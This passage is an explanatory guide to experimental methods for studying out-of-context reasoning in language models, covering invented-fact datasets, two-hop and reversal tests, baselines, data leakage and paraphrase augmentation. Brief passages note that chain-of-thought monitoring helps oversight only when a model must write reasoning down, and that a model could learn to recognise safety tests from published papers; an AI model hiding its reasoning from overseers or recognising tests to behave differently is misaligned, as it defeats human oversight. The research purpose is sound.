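# Experimental methodology for studying out-of-context reasoning in language models

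## What is an out-of-context reasoning experiment?

In out-of-context reasoning, a language model draws a conclusion from things it learned in training without writing out the steps of the inference. A language model is a program that continues text, and ChatGPT and similar assistants run on one. A model's context window holds everything it can read when it answers: the question, any accompanying instructions or documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Reasoning is out of context when none of its steps appear in that window.

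Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, illustrates the definition by asking which writer won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model told to answer immediately replies "Camilo José Cela". The answer depends on two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year, but the model writes out neither. Evans presumes that the model combined them internally, which would be out-of-context reasoning. If a model instead writes out both facts before answering, it is reasoning in context, because it can read back the intermediate step, 1989. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought (CoT), and a test that forbids them a no-CoT test.

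Models can reach the same answer in different ways, so the answer alone does not show how a model got there. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), who published the first definition of the term in *Taken out of context*, illustrate this with a chatbot that replies in German to an English question about the weather. The prompt may contain an instruction to answer in German. The model may have seen the same prompt with a German reply in training and reproduce that reply from memory. Or its training text may have included only two separate statements, that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German, while the prompt mentions only the company. The model has to infer something only in the last case. Their definition differs a little from Evans's. It requires that a training document influence the output even though seeing the link between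 the document and the prompt takes a "sophisticated semantic understanding", a notion they acknowledge they do not define rigorously. Evans emphasizes the missing steps and notes that other definitions exist.

He also acknowledges that researchers often do not know whether a model reasoned or remembered. He writes that the answer about Swift is probably not memorised. Experiments on out-of-context reasoning try to reduce this uncertainty by controlling the training text. The experimenter can then say which conclusions the model could have memorised from that text and which it had to infer.

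The distinction also matters in practice. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, observe that people can oversee an AI system by reading its chain of thought, but this helps only to the extent that the system needs to write its reasoning down. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, worry that if developers delete a dangerous fact from the training text, the model could still piece it together from the hints that remain.

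### Weights, training and probabilities

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, not in a file of sentences it can look up. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. The "8B" in Llama 3 8B means that the model has about eight billion of them. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it runs one forward pass, a calculation that goes through a fixed stack of layers in order and ends with a probability for every possible next token.

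Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a very large body of text. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next word, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the error (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). Nobody has to supply the correct answers because they are already in the text. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a small dataset, and most experiments on out-of-context reasoning use it to insert new facts. The alternative is training from scratch, which starts from random weights and uses only data that the experimenter controls.

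An epoch is one pass through the training set. If the set contains 300 copies of a sentence and training lasts five epochs, the model is trained on that sentence 1,500 times. The number of epochs is a hyperparameter, a training setting that the experimenter chooses. Other hyperparameters include the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change in each update, and the batch size, the number of examples used in each update. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models.

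Experimenters can score a model in two ways. The first is exact-match accuracy, the fraction of the model's written answers that exactly match the correct answer. The model often generates these answers at temperature zero, meaning it always picks the most likely token. The second is log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, whether or not it would generate that answer. The log-probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely.

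Suppose a dataset contains 200 invented cities. A model that has learned the list but not which city belongs to which person gives each city a probability of 1/200, so chance level is a log-probability of about −5.3. If training raises the probability of the right city to 1/20, its log-probability rises to about −3.0, but exact-match accuracy can stay at zero because another city is still more likely. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct tokens, averaged over the text.

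### The standard procedure

Balesni et al. built a dataset of fictional couples that makes a good running example. In one case, Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in Showing, and the question is which city Russ's spouse was born in. The names are odd because the researchers wanted each to be a single token. An experiment on this question has six steps.

1. Write the facts. A fact about invented people is a fictitious fact, one that the model cannot have met before. Each goes into a document of its own, so that no training text mentions Russ and Showing together.

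2. Train on them, usually by fine-tuning and usually in many wordings. Balesni and colleagues paraphrased every question and answer 30 times from templates.

3. Check that the model recalls each fact. "Who is Russ married to?" and "In which city was Hay born?" are one-hop questions: a single stored fact answers each. Without this check a later failure is uninterpretable, since the model may simply not have learned who Russ's wife is. Recall is also a lower bar than use. In the chatbot study even the smallest models came to recall the descriptions on prompts they had not seen in training, while their ability to act on the descriptions lagged behind.

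4. Ask a held-out question, one that is absent from training and needs inference. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question, because its answer requires two stored facts. Hay is the bridge entity, the middle item that links the facts and that the question leaves out. The training set may contain questions of this shape about other couples, with their answers. Such auxiliary demonstrations give the model a chance to learn the form of the inference, and the experimenter then tests only couples that had none.

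5. Forbid written reasoning. Balesni's team told the model to answer directly, with no other text before or after the answer. They also ran the question with a chain of thought allowed, where a good reply is that the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. Success there shows that the model can use both facts once it may write the bridge down. Some newer systems reason by default, which makes the ban harder to enforce. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, could not switch reasoning off in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so he supplied the opening of its reply himself and marked every response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He allows a small chance that some reasoning went on without the service reporting it.

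6. Compare with a baseline, the score that a model would reach without the inference. The obvious choice is the same model before fine-tuning, but Treutlein and colleagues found that untrained models often refuse questions about things they have never heard of, which makes the baseline artificially low. For most of their tests they kept the target answer and swapped in the wrong question. In the running example, this means checking how often the model says "Showing" when the question concerns somebody else's spouse.

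### Four kinds of test

Researchers vary step 4 more than any other step, and most experiments test one of four kinds of inference. Evans recommends the 2023 papers for their designs, but their scores are out of date because, as he warns, the papers tested much weaker models than today's.

Some out-of-context reasoning experiments train a model on a description of how a fictitious chatbot behaves, then test whether the model behaves that way when a prompt calls for that chatbot. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and their co-authors invented seven such chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which gives the international calling code of any country. The training text about these seven contains no examples of the behaviour.

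*Reversing a fact.* *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". The models almost never produced the name, although GPT-4 makes the same inference easily when the sentence is in its prompt. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse.

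Some experiments test whether a model can combine two facts, as in the example of Russ, Hay and Showing. Experimenters can also use real facts, as in the question about Taylor Swift, but then they have less control over what the model has already read. On two-hop questions about real facts, Greenblatt measured 9.7% accuracy for GPT-4 and 46% for Gemini 3 Pro, which rose to 60% when the prompt also contained a meaningless count from 1 to 300. Balesni's models stayed at chance on pairs of invented facts when the two facts were taught separately.

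Some experiments test whether a model can infer a hidden fact or rule from many examples. Treutlein et al. fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identifies the city, but the fine-tuned model could often say that City 50337 is Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In other versions, the model had to infer a coin's bias from individual flips, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

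### Rival explanations of a success

If the model answers "Showing", it may have gone from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing. It could also have reached that answer in at least four other ways, and Balesni et al. call a correct answer reached in one of those ways a spurious success.

The most familiar problem is earlier exposure. If an experiment uses real people, the pretraining text may state the conclusion outright, so that the model only has to repeat it. Researchers usually avoid this by inventing names, which is why the example is about Russ instead of a film star.

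The prompt can also contain a cue. "In which city was Russ's spouse, Hay, born?" requires only one hop because it names the bridge, Hay. The model can also create the cue itself by writing "Hay" before the answer, "Showing", in which case the reasoning takes place in the context window.

A model may also answer by direct association. If a single training document says that Russ married Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, the model may learn to predict "Showing" from "Russ" without first recalling Hay. Balesni et al. found that no-CoT accuracy rose above zero when both facts were in one document, and they speculate that direct association explains part of the difference. They still count the result as a form of two-hop reasoning, which seems generous if that explanation is right.

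Last, fine-tuning may have made the answer more common regardless of the question. Fine-tuning on many sentences that contain "Showing" makes the word a more likely reply to any question about a city. Treutlein's group faced the same problem with functions. A model asked to name an unknown function will sometimes answer "x + 14" whatever its training data contained, and that answer will occasionally be correct. The swapped questions in step 6 are meant to detect this.

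### Rival explanations of a failure

If the model answers with the wrong city, it may be unable to combine facts without writing them down, or it may never have learned the facts in a usable form. In the second case, it may complete the exact sentence from training but fail when a question asks about the same fact in a different way. In the chatbot study, GPT-3 did hardly better than an untrained model after training on 300 copies of each description in a single wording, but it improved once the researchers reworded the descriptions.

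Scoring can also miss a success. Exact match marks "the city of Showing" as wrong if the key says "Showing". In the reversal experiments, when tested in the same direction as training, the largest GPT-3 model scored 96.7% when it had to supply a name and 50.0% when it had to supply a description. The researchers attribute part of that gap to exact match being an easier test for names. They also suggest that GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold information about individuals, so it might decline to name a celebrity's parent whom it could name.

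The training settings may also cause a failure. If the learning rate is too low, the model doesn't learn the facts, and if it trains for too many epochs, it can memorize the sentences without learning their content. Experimenters therefore try a range of settings, but each run costs money, and Berglund, Tong and their co-authors searched on a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights, then used the best settings on models with up to 175 billion. Balesni's team worries more broadly that fine-tuning on a small artificial dataset may differ so much from how models acquire facts in pretraining that a failure after fine-tuning is weak evidence about what the model can do. Their own models performed at chance when both facts in a pair were invented, but could sometimes answer when one was real.

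## Why use invented people and facts, and what can still leak from earlier training?

If a model correctly names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, that doesn't show how it got the answer. Its pretraining text may have included a trivia quiz with the same question, or a page about 1989 that listed her birth and Cela's prize a few lines apart. To rule this out, a researcher would have to find every passage that states the conclusion or puts the two facts together, in any wording and any language. Developers rarely publish the full pretraining text, and Balesni and colleagues call filtering at that scale notoriously difficult. They cite earlier work in which memorised answers explained much, but not all, of the success on real two-hop questions, and they decline to draw a strong conclusion from it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) warns that even with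 full access to the data, it is hard to estimate how common a single fact is.

The same problem limits tests of reversal on real people. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents, they called their conclusions tentative because they did not know what was in the model's training data. If GPT-4 can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise, the training data may have contained the fact in both orders.

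Invented facts make the search unnecessary, because nobody wrote about Russ and Hay before the experiment.

### Building a fictitious dataset

For *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues built one of the simpler datasets. GPT-4 made up names from fanciful words, such as ReverentDawn and XenoGlimmer, and wrote ten sentence templates for each type of fact. The researchers then gave each person a random birth year between 1991 and 2010 and derived the relations between people from the years. A model might learn that XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor share a birth year and that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010. It is then asked for XenoGlimmer's birth year. With twenty possible years, guessing scores 5%. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, scored 5.0% on this kind of question after fine-tuning, and 100% when the two facts were in its prompt.

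Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wanted the invented documents in *FictionalQA* to resemble text on the web. They had GPT-4o write 100 short premises for fictional events, with a year and a few random words in each prompt to vary the premises. GPT-4o expanded each premise into a list of people, places, dates and causes, then turned each list into 15 documents, including news articles, social media feeds and corporate manuals. It then wrote five questions per document, 7,500 in all. The researchers discarded duplicates and every question that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the document, which left 3,036.

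A made-up name may turn out to exist. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly thorough filter for such names. The researchers generated names from the letter and word patterns of real ones, checked the cities and countries against GeoNames (a database of place names) and web searches, and compared the results with English word lists. They removed the matches and paired the remaining names at random. They still do not claim that every name is absent from the pretraining text, because they cannot see all of it.

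Web searches can miss things that the model reacts to. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), the researchers searched for each of their made-up entities and found none. They then measured whether Llama-3.3-70B could tell the real entities from the made-up ones, and dropped the five of 156 candidates that fell on the wrong side of their threshold, four of which were made-up. Those four names may have appeared in the model's training data, or they may just have sounded real, but the difference hardly matters for the experiment.

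Outside researchers can count how often a name appears in a model's training text only if that text is public, which GPT-4o's is not. Researchers trained the Pythia models only on The Pile, an open text collection, and *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports how often sampled names occur in it. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between zero and two times. Where the median was two, at least half of the invented names of that type appeared twice or more, presumably by coincidence.

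### Why random pairing matters more than invented names

An invented name can still make the answer guessable if whoever wrote the dataset chose the name and the answer to fit each other. When asked for a composer and a work, GPT-4 produced Uriah Hawthorne and *Abyssal Melodies*, which are similar in tone. Another model trained on much of the same text could associate the two for the same reason, and match the name to the work without having learned that Hawthorne composed it.

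Random pairing prevents a model from using a name's associations to guess better than chance. If the experimenter fixes the names first and then draws each answer from a list of N equally likely ones, the draw is independent of everything the model knew beforehand, so a guess based on earlier knowledge is right with probability 1/N. With twenty possible years, a model that thinks ReverentDawn sounds like someone born in the early 1990s will be right about one time in twenty, the same as a model that picks a year at random.

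Assigning facts at random prevents false successes, even when the names are real. If an experimenter assigns random favourite colours to real footballers, knowing about football does not help a model guess them. Inventing the footballers but letting a language model choose colours that suit them does not give this protection. Invented names are still useful because they keep out old facts that compete with the new ones, which mostly prevents false failures. For example, a model may have read an interview in which a real footballer names a different colour.

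Random pairing protects against guessing by tone on average, but a small dataset can still favor such guesses by chance. A model that matched 30 names to 30 descriptions purely by tone would get one pair right on average, but three or more right about 8% of the time. An experimenter who reports a small effect on 30 pairs should therefore repeat the experiment with a second random pairing.

In the reversal experiments, GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions together, as pairs. Berglund and colleagues randomised only which pairs the models saw with the name first, with the description first, or in both orders. This did little harm to their result, because any fit between a name and its description would have raised the probability of the correct name, and they found that probability no higher than a random name's. If they had reported that models can reverse facts, the pairing would have been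 an obvious thing to question.

### What names and plausible facts give away

A fictional person's name can suggest their country. In one of their datasets, Balesni and colleagues linked fictional people to real countries of birth, and their example is Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, born in Finland. Virtanen is one of the most common surnames in Finland, so a model could answer a question about her country's capital from the surname alone. The researchers write that shortcuts cannot produce above-chance scores in this experiment. That seems too strong for the nationality questions, unless they assigned the countries at random and the match is a coincidence. The surname does not explain their results on other subjects, such as favourite programming languages (Nadia's is Scala). First names can also suggest when someone was born. A reader would guess that Mildred was born before Kayla, and a language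 model probably would too.

Names that are also ordinary words have meanings the model learned in earlier training. One experiment by Balesni's group needed single-token names such as Hay and Showing, because the researchers trained a layer inside the model to predict the token of the bridge entity. The model has often seen "Showing" as a participle and almost never as a city. Because the pairing is random, this cannot favour the right city over the wrong ones, but it can make some cities harder to produce than others, which adds noise and may cause a few false failures. The word-list filter in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* excludes such names, which leaves longer strings that a model has to produce over several tokens.

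A model can also guess some facts without any help from the name. In one reversal experiment, Berglund's team fine-tuned models on instructions such as replying "Charlotte's Web" when asked about a favourite childhood book. When the instruction gave the answer before the question, accuracy stayed below 7%, but this was still higher than replies picked at random from the training set would have scored. The researchers attribute the difference to the model matching answers to questions by meaning, since a model that has seen a list of answers tends to offer a book when asked about a book.

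FictionalQA measures this effect most clearly. Kirchenbauer's team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two-thirds of the invented events, mixed with ordinary web text, then asked it four-option multiple-choice questions about all the events.

| Questions about | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

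The model gained 13.4 points on events it had read about and 12.9 points on events it had not. Fine-tuning on web text alone produced no such gain, so the invented documents caused the improvement, but hardly any of it seems to come from knowing particular facts. Someone who compared only the two numbers in the first row would have concluded that the model improved by learning the facts.

Part of the explanation is that the wrong options were poor. One question asked who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon, and only one of the four choices, Thomas Bright, was a person. The model went from a wrong answer to the right one even though the event was not in its training data. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, and more than a quarter of the newly correct answers came from questions where the model had first picked that option. Kirchenbauer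 and colleagues found no clear difference between the trained and untrained questions that the model learned to answer, and conclude that it mostly picked up general patterns of the fictional text. In 2026 they released a second set of multiple-choice questions, written from scratch by a model, that is less affected by these faults, but their reported experiments use the first set.

Two features of their filter may explain why it missed the problem. GPT-4o could reply that it did not know, so it may have declined to answer questions it would have guessed correctly if forced to choose. It also answered without seeing any options, while the tested models chose from a list. A question that is hard to answer without options can be easy when three of the options are implausible.

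### New chatbots, old tasks

The chatbot experiments used invented companies and chatbots, but the behaviour was familiar. GPT-3's pretraining data included a great deal of German, so the model only had to link Pangolin to a skill it already had. Berglund and colleagues list this among their limitations and say a tougher test would use tasks that have no examples in pretraining.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model, one on a full set of chatbot descriptions and one on the same set without the descriptions of Pangolin. They then trained both copies with a small reward for cheerful film reviews and a reward ten times as large for replies in German, which the prompt never mentioned. The first copy soon replied in German 88% of the time, while the second never discovered the larger reward. So pretraining alone did not produce the habit of answering in German, although it did provide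 the ability.

A small follow-up in 2023 used the same set-up with less familiar tasks, adding six chatbots with 300 reworded descriptions each. Fox replies with a number much larger than the one it receives, Parrot gives the colour of a fruit, Bluebird says whether an object is bigger than a car, and Lizard names the month of a holiday. Hedgehog predicts a soaring price for Ethereum and a crash for Bitcoin. Octopus gives an object's shape if the input is in capitals and its colour otherwise. The comparison model had not seen the new descriptions.

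The results were mixed and mostly weak. Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, did no better than guessing. Davinci, the largest, beat the comparison model on the holiday and number tasks, which were plausibly the easiest. It also appeared to succeed on the cryptocurrency task, but the experimenter read the replies and found that the success was spurious. He concluded that out-of-context reasoning works for novel tasks, but much less well than for familiar ones.

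That conclusion rests on six tasks and on models that are now far out of date. The new tasks may also have been harder than the old ones, since nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. Scores on a full evaluation of the chatbot tasks ranged from 32% to 50% depending on the prompt format. It also isn't clear how novel the new tasks were, since a model that has read about Halloween, for example, has also read about October. Pretraining probably did lack a short label for each task, like "sentiment analysis" or "German", that a description could attach to a chatbot's name.

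### When the test set becomes training text

Once someone publishes an invented fact, it can end up in the training data of later models. The abstract of the reversal paper states that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* and includes the question of who composed it, and a later page gives the same fact in the opposite order. Training text collected after September 2023 may include both versions, along with blog posts and talks that reuse the example. The code and data for most of these experiments are also on public websites. Berglund and colleagues similarly worried that a model could learn to recognise safety tests from the papers and code that describe them.

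It is uncertain how much leakage matters for fictitious facts. Kirchenbauer's group cites evidence that fairly small amounts of leaked test material, copied or reworded, can inflate scores on ordinary benchmarks. Test material could leak through rewriting, because developers now use models to turn web pages into new training text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) audits such text by flagging any document that shares ten consecutive words or tokens with a test item. In the worst case, the audit flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%), which the researchers call negligible.

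For general benchmarks it probably is, but the audit did not look at invented facts, and it would miss a test item reworded throughout. A few documents might also have more effect when nothing else in the corpus mentions the names. On the other hand, FictionalQA's documents made up 5% of each training batch, and Kirchenbauer's team says it is an open question whether such facts would leave any trace at 0.0005%. I can only speculate, but a famous example repeated on many pages seems more likely to leak than a single row of a data file.

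The easiest precaution is to generate a new dataset for each study, which both the FictionalQA pipeline and the reversal-curse code allow. Experimenters should also change the random seed, since the same code with the same seed may rebuild the published pairs. They should check the new names too, because language models tend to reuse similar names. For example, the options for one FictionalQA question include Dr. Lila Harrington, Lillian Abbott and Lila Sorvino.

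Publishers of a dataset can put a unique marker string in every file. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete the string. Filtering works only if developers do it, and it misses a blog post that quotes the examples without the marker. Withholding the pairings is safer. If a team publishes its names, templates and code but keeps the table of who was born where, a later model trained on the published material would still do no better than chance at matching people to birthplaces. This works only because the pairing is random. If the names were correlated with the birthplaces, a model could use the published list to infer them.

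### Checking for leaks

The first check is to ask the model the test questions before fine-tuning. Open questions work poorly because the model may refuse to answer, as Treutlein's team found. It is better to give the model the possible answers and compare their log-probabilities. With 240 questions and 20 equally common answers, a model with no cues should rank the right answer first about 12 times, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. A count of 20 or more would suggest that the names, the facts or an earlier publication are leaking information about the answers.

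Testing the fine-tuned model on shuffled answers cannot replace this check. Balesni and colleagues compared the model's loss on the correct answers with its loss on answers taken from other questions, which shows whether the model connects each answer with its own question. But a model could make that connection from a Finnish surname alone, and it would still pass.

But the untrained model's score can also understate how well it could answer without learning the facts. Fine-tuning teaches a model the format and general character of the answers, which may let it benefit from cues it previously did not use. The FictionalQA gain on events left out of training shows how large this effect can be. A fairer baseline for a claim about learned facts is therefore a model fine-tuned on other facts of the same kind.

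The second check is to randomly re-pair the same names and answers, keep the wording unchanged, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model. Suppose Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth is now Peru. When asked for the capital of that country, a model that uses the training facts should answer Lima, while one that relies on her surname will still answer Helsinki. If a model does better on the original pairs than on several random pairings, by more than the random pairings differ among themselves, some of its accuracy comes from what it learned before the experiment.

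Each new pairing requires another training run, and the facts in some datasets are hard to re-pair. Researchers can swap birth years and cities freely. In FictionalQA news stories, they can swap the names of two entrepreneurs, but swapping the causes of two accidents would leave articles that make no sense, and a model's failure to learn from those articles would be hard to interpret.

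## Why must facts be taught in many wordings, and what do the rewordings add?

A model may learn nothing usable from an invented fact if every training document states it in the same words. Berglund and colleagues found this in the first of their chatbot experiments. Besides Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which gives calling codes, they invented five other chatbots. Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Narwhal judges whether a text is positive or negative, Kakapo picks out the name in a text, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Quokka replies to everything that it is helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a one-sentence description of each, with no examples of the seven chatbots at work. They then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, in a prompt that named the chatbot but not its task, and averaged the accuracy over the seven. (In a harder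 version, where the prompt gave only an alias such as the maker's name, no model scored above 9%.)

After training on 300 copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training. It scored lower after five epochs than after one. The researchers attributed even the 6% to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

They then replaced the copies with paraphrases. They wrote five versions of each description by hand and asked ChatGPT for more, 30 at a time, in varied phrasing and style. They kept only sentences that contained required words, such as "German", and generated more until each chatbot had 300 descriptions. One description was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". After one epoch of training on these descriptions, accuracy was 17%.

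That average probably combines very different scores for the individual chatbots. When the researchers added 50 auxiliary demonstrations for each of three extra chatbots, the average rose to 37%. GPT-3 scored 100% on Quokka's stock phrase, 70% on antonyms, 60% on calling codes, about 10% on sentiment and on names, and zero on German and on incorrect answers. A model that scored 100% on Quokka's phrase and zero on the other six tasks would average 14%, so the 17% average may come mostly from one or two chatbots.

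One experiment tested how much variety the model needed by changing only the share of descriptions that were paraphrases instead of copies. With no paraphrases, accuracy was about 0%, even though the training set included the auxiliary demonstrations. With 10% paraphrases, accuracy was clearly above the untrained model's 2%. If the paraphrases were spread evenly, 10% means about 30 wordings and 270 copies per chatbot. Extra exposure can't explain the gain, because the number of documents stayed the same. But replacing a copy with a paraphrase can change the content as well as the wording, and this test does not separate the two effects.

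Berglund's team concluded that paraphrasing was necessary and sufficient for out-of-context reasoning in their setup. Paraphrasing is not necessary in every setup, since a two-hop experiment in 2025 succeeded without it.

### Why repetition is not enough

A model trained on 300 copies of one sentence can reduce its loss by memorizing that "German" follows "The Pangolin chatbot responds in". Training doesn't reward it for connecting German with Pangolin in any other setting. When the wording varies, one memorized string no longer predicts the text reliably, but the link between the name and the task stays the same.

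Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, tested this idea on 120,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. They made short biographies from templates, trained small models on either one or five biographies per person, and tested the models on each person's facts in three other biographies. For Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, the table gives the share of answers whose first token was correct.

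| Biographies per person in training | Wording seen in training | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95.8% | 15.4% |
| Five | 95.4% | 94.7% |

A second small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave nearly the same result (13.8% and 95.1% on new wording). With one biography per person, a researcher who tested only the training wording would conclude that the model had learned the facts well.

Wang and his co-authors explain the difference through attention, which is how much weight a model gives each earlier token when predicting the next. Their analysis of a simplified one-layer model shows that training increases attention to tokens that narrow down the answer and reduces it for tokens that occur with many different answers. With more biographies per person, each template word occurs with more answers, so it predicts the answer less well and the model relies more on the person's name. In the two larger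 models, those trained on several biographies per person did attend more to names. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the shift in attention causes the better recall, and the mathematics depends on simplifications that the researchers acknowledge.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) traces at least part of the benefit of varied wording to the embeddings and unembeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output. Small models trained on text with little variety generalised poorly. When the researchers gave such a model the embeddings or unembeddings of one trained on varied text, its other parts could learn a solution that generalised, even from the unvaried text.

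Both experiments test how well a model learns from its training text, and the biography test measures only recall. Varied wording seems to help a model store a fact in a form it can retrieve when asked new questions. The model may still fail to draw a conclusion from the fact, as the smallest chatbot models did, and paraphrases did not fix the reversal curse.

### What else a paraphrase can add

The rewording "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" mentions the language before the chatbot, reversing the order in the original description. This was harmless in the chatbot test, where the model has to get from Pangolin to German, but in a test of reversal it would teach the model the answer. ChatGPT was instructed to use new phrasing and to write sentences sufficiently different from the examples, which encouraged such changes.

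A rewording can also demonstrate the task. A language model asked for 30 lively sentences about Aardvark might write "Ask Aardvark about Australia and it will tell you +61". A model trained on that sentence has seen an example of the behaviour, but the experiment is supposed to test whether a description is enough. Berglund and colleagues checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example, though they accepted that some added extraneous information.

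This risk remains even when the facts are invented, since ChatGPT knew many calling codes even though it knew nothing about Aardvark. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes the same risk, which it calls distillation effects, in rewriting ordinary training text. The rewritten text can reflect what the rewriting model knows instead of what the source contains.

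Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, wrote 75 invented news items with five test questions each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a test question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The researchers had the models generate extra training data from each item as paraphrases, implications, or questions with answers. In one comparison on a model with 14 billion weights, paraphrases were ineffective, while implications and questions both helped considerably.

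Training on questions and answers about a new fact can help a model learn it, but it can also confound a study of out-of-context reasoning. For example, a natural question about addiplication, an invented arithmetic operation, is what 2 and 5 give. The answer, 35, is a worked example, and a model trained on several of these may learn the operation from them without ever using the definition.

Rewordings can also change how often a fact appears in training. A single paraphrase may name the chatbot three times, and a long one contains more text to learn from than a short one. Heavy exposure can make a model bring up the fact in response to unrelated questions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found this in *Believe It or Not*, where they trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of documents about one false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. To prevent it, they had to mark the documents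 with a tag and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

### The creative paraphrases

In the small 2023 follow-up that added Fox and Octopus to the chatbots, the experimenter also had GPT-4 rewrite the task descriptions as reports, poems and other unusual forms. One described Narwhal as a detective who searches sentences for their sentiment. Adding these paraphrases to the training set raised the score on the calling-code task by about 70 points and on the German task from 0% to 20%. The names and sentiment tasks gained about 8 points each, and the other tasks did not benefit. A further batch of paraphrases did not help.

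Greater variety may have increased out-of-context reasoning here, but the result has several other possible explanations. The creative paraphrases were extra documents, so the model saw more text about each chatbot, and the auxiliary demonstrations became a smaller part of the training set. The new texts could also have contained examples of the chatbots' behavior. A poem about Aardvark could include a country and its code, and a report on Pangolin might quote a German greeting. Such examples would fit the pattern of gains, but this is only a guess, and the experimenter found it unclear which paraphrases were helping.

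The starting accuracy is also odd, because a task must start at 30% or lower to gain 70 points, yet Berglund and colleagues had measured 60% on calling codes with ordinary paraphrases. The follow-up used a newer version of the model and scored answers more strictly, so some of the gain may make up for accuracy lost to those changes. The rises of 8 points could well be noise, given how much the follow-up's scores depended on the prompt format.

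### When the rewriting model does the reasoning

Augmentation changes what an experiment tests most when the rewriting model is allowed to draw inferences. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on the invented celebrities from the reversal experiments. For some celebrities, the training data always gave the name before the description. The model then had to choose the name that matched a description from four options. It was almost never right after plain fine-tuning, but nearly always right with the whole training set in its prompt. It did about as well after fine-tuning on data that a language model had augmented.

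The augmentation instructions ask the rewriting model for "novel statements and rephrasings" that follow from each sentence. In their example, "trillips are taller than zax" should produce both "trillips have greater height than zax" and "zax are shorter than trillips". Only the first is a paraphrase, because the second reverses the order of the comparison. In a companion dataset, a model learns that femp are more dangerous than glon and must then choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and its opposite. This augmentation can therefore put the correct answer in the training set.

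A second kind of augmentation gives the rewriting model the whole training set in its prompt and asks it to connect one document with the rest, stating every consequence it can find. If the training set contained the facts about Russ and Hay, this would produce sentences saying that Russ's spouse was born in Showing.

Lampinen and colleagues wanted to make fine-tuned models more useful, and their method does. They say openly that it uses computation on in-context inference during training so that the model needs less help later. But this inference happens in the context window of the rewriting model, before fine-tuning starts, so the fine-tuned model only has to recall a conclusion it has read. A researcher who used the same data to show that models can reverse facts out of context would be measuring recall of reversed facts, which is much easier than reversing them.

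After plain fine-tuning, the model scored almost zero, although random guessing among four names would give 25%. The researchers found that the model always preferred names that had appeared after a description in training, and the tested celebrities' names had appeared only before one. Any augmentation that puts those names at the end of some sentences would remove this disadvantage, even if the model learned nothing about who did what. That could raise the score to about 25%, but not to near 100%.

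Their largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in short encyclopedia-style articles, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Plain fine-tuning on these articles did better than chance on reversals. The researchers suggest that other sentences in the articles helped the model infer the reversals indirectly. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" through "eagles have wings". Rich, consistent documents can therefore support a conclusion that none of them states, and the model may reach it by association rather than by reversing a fact.

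### Which kinds of variety matter

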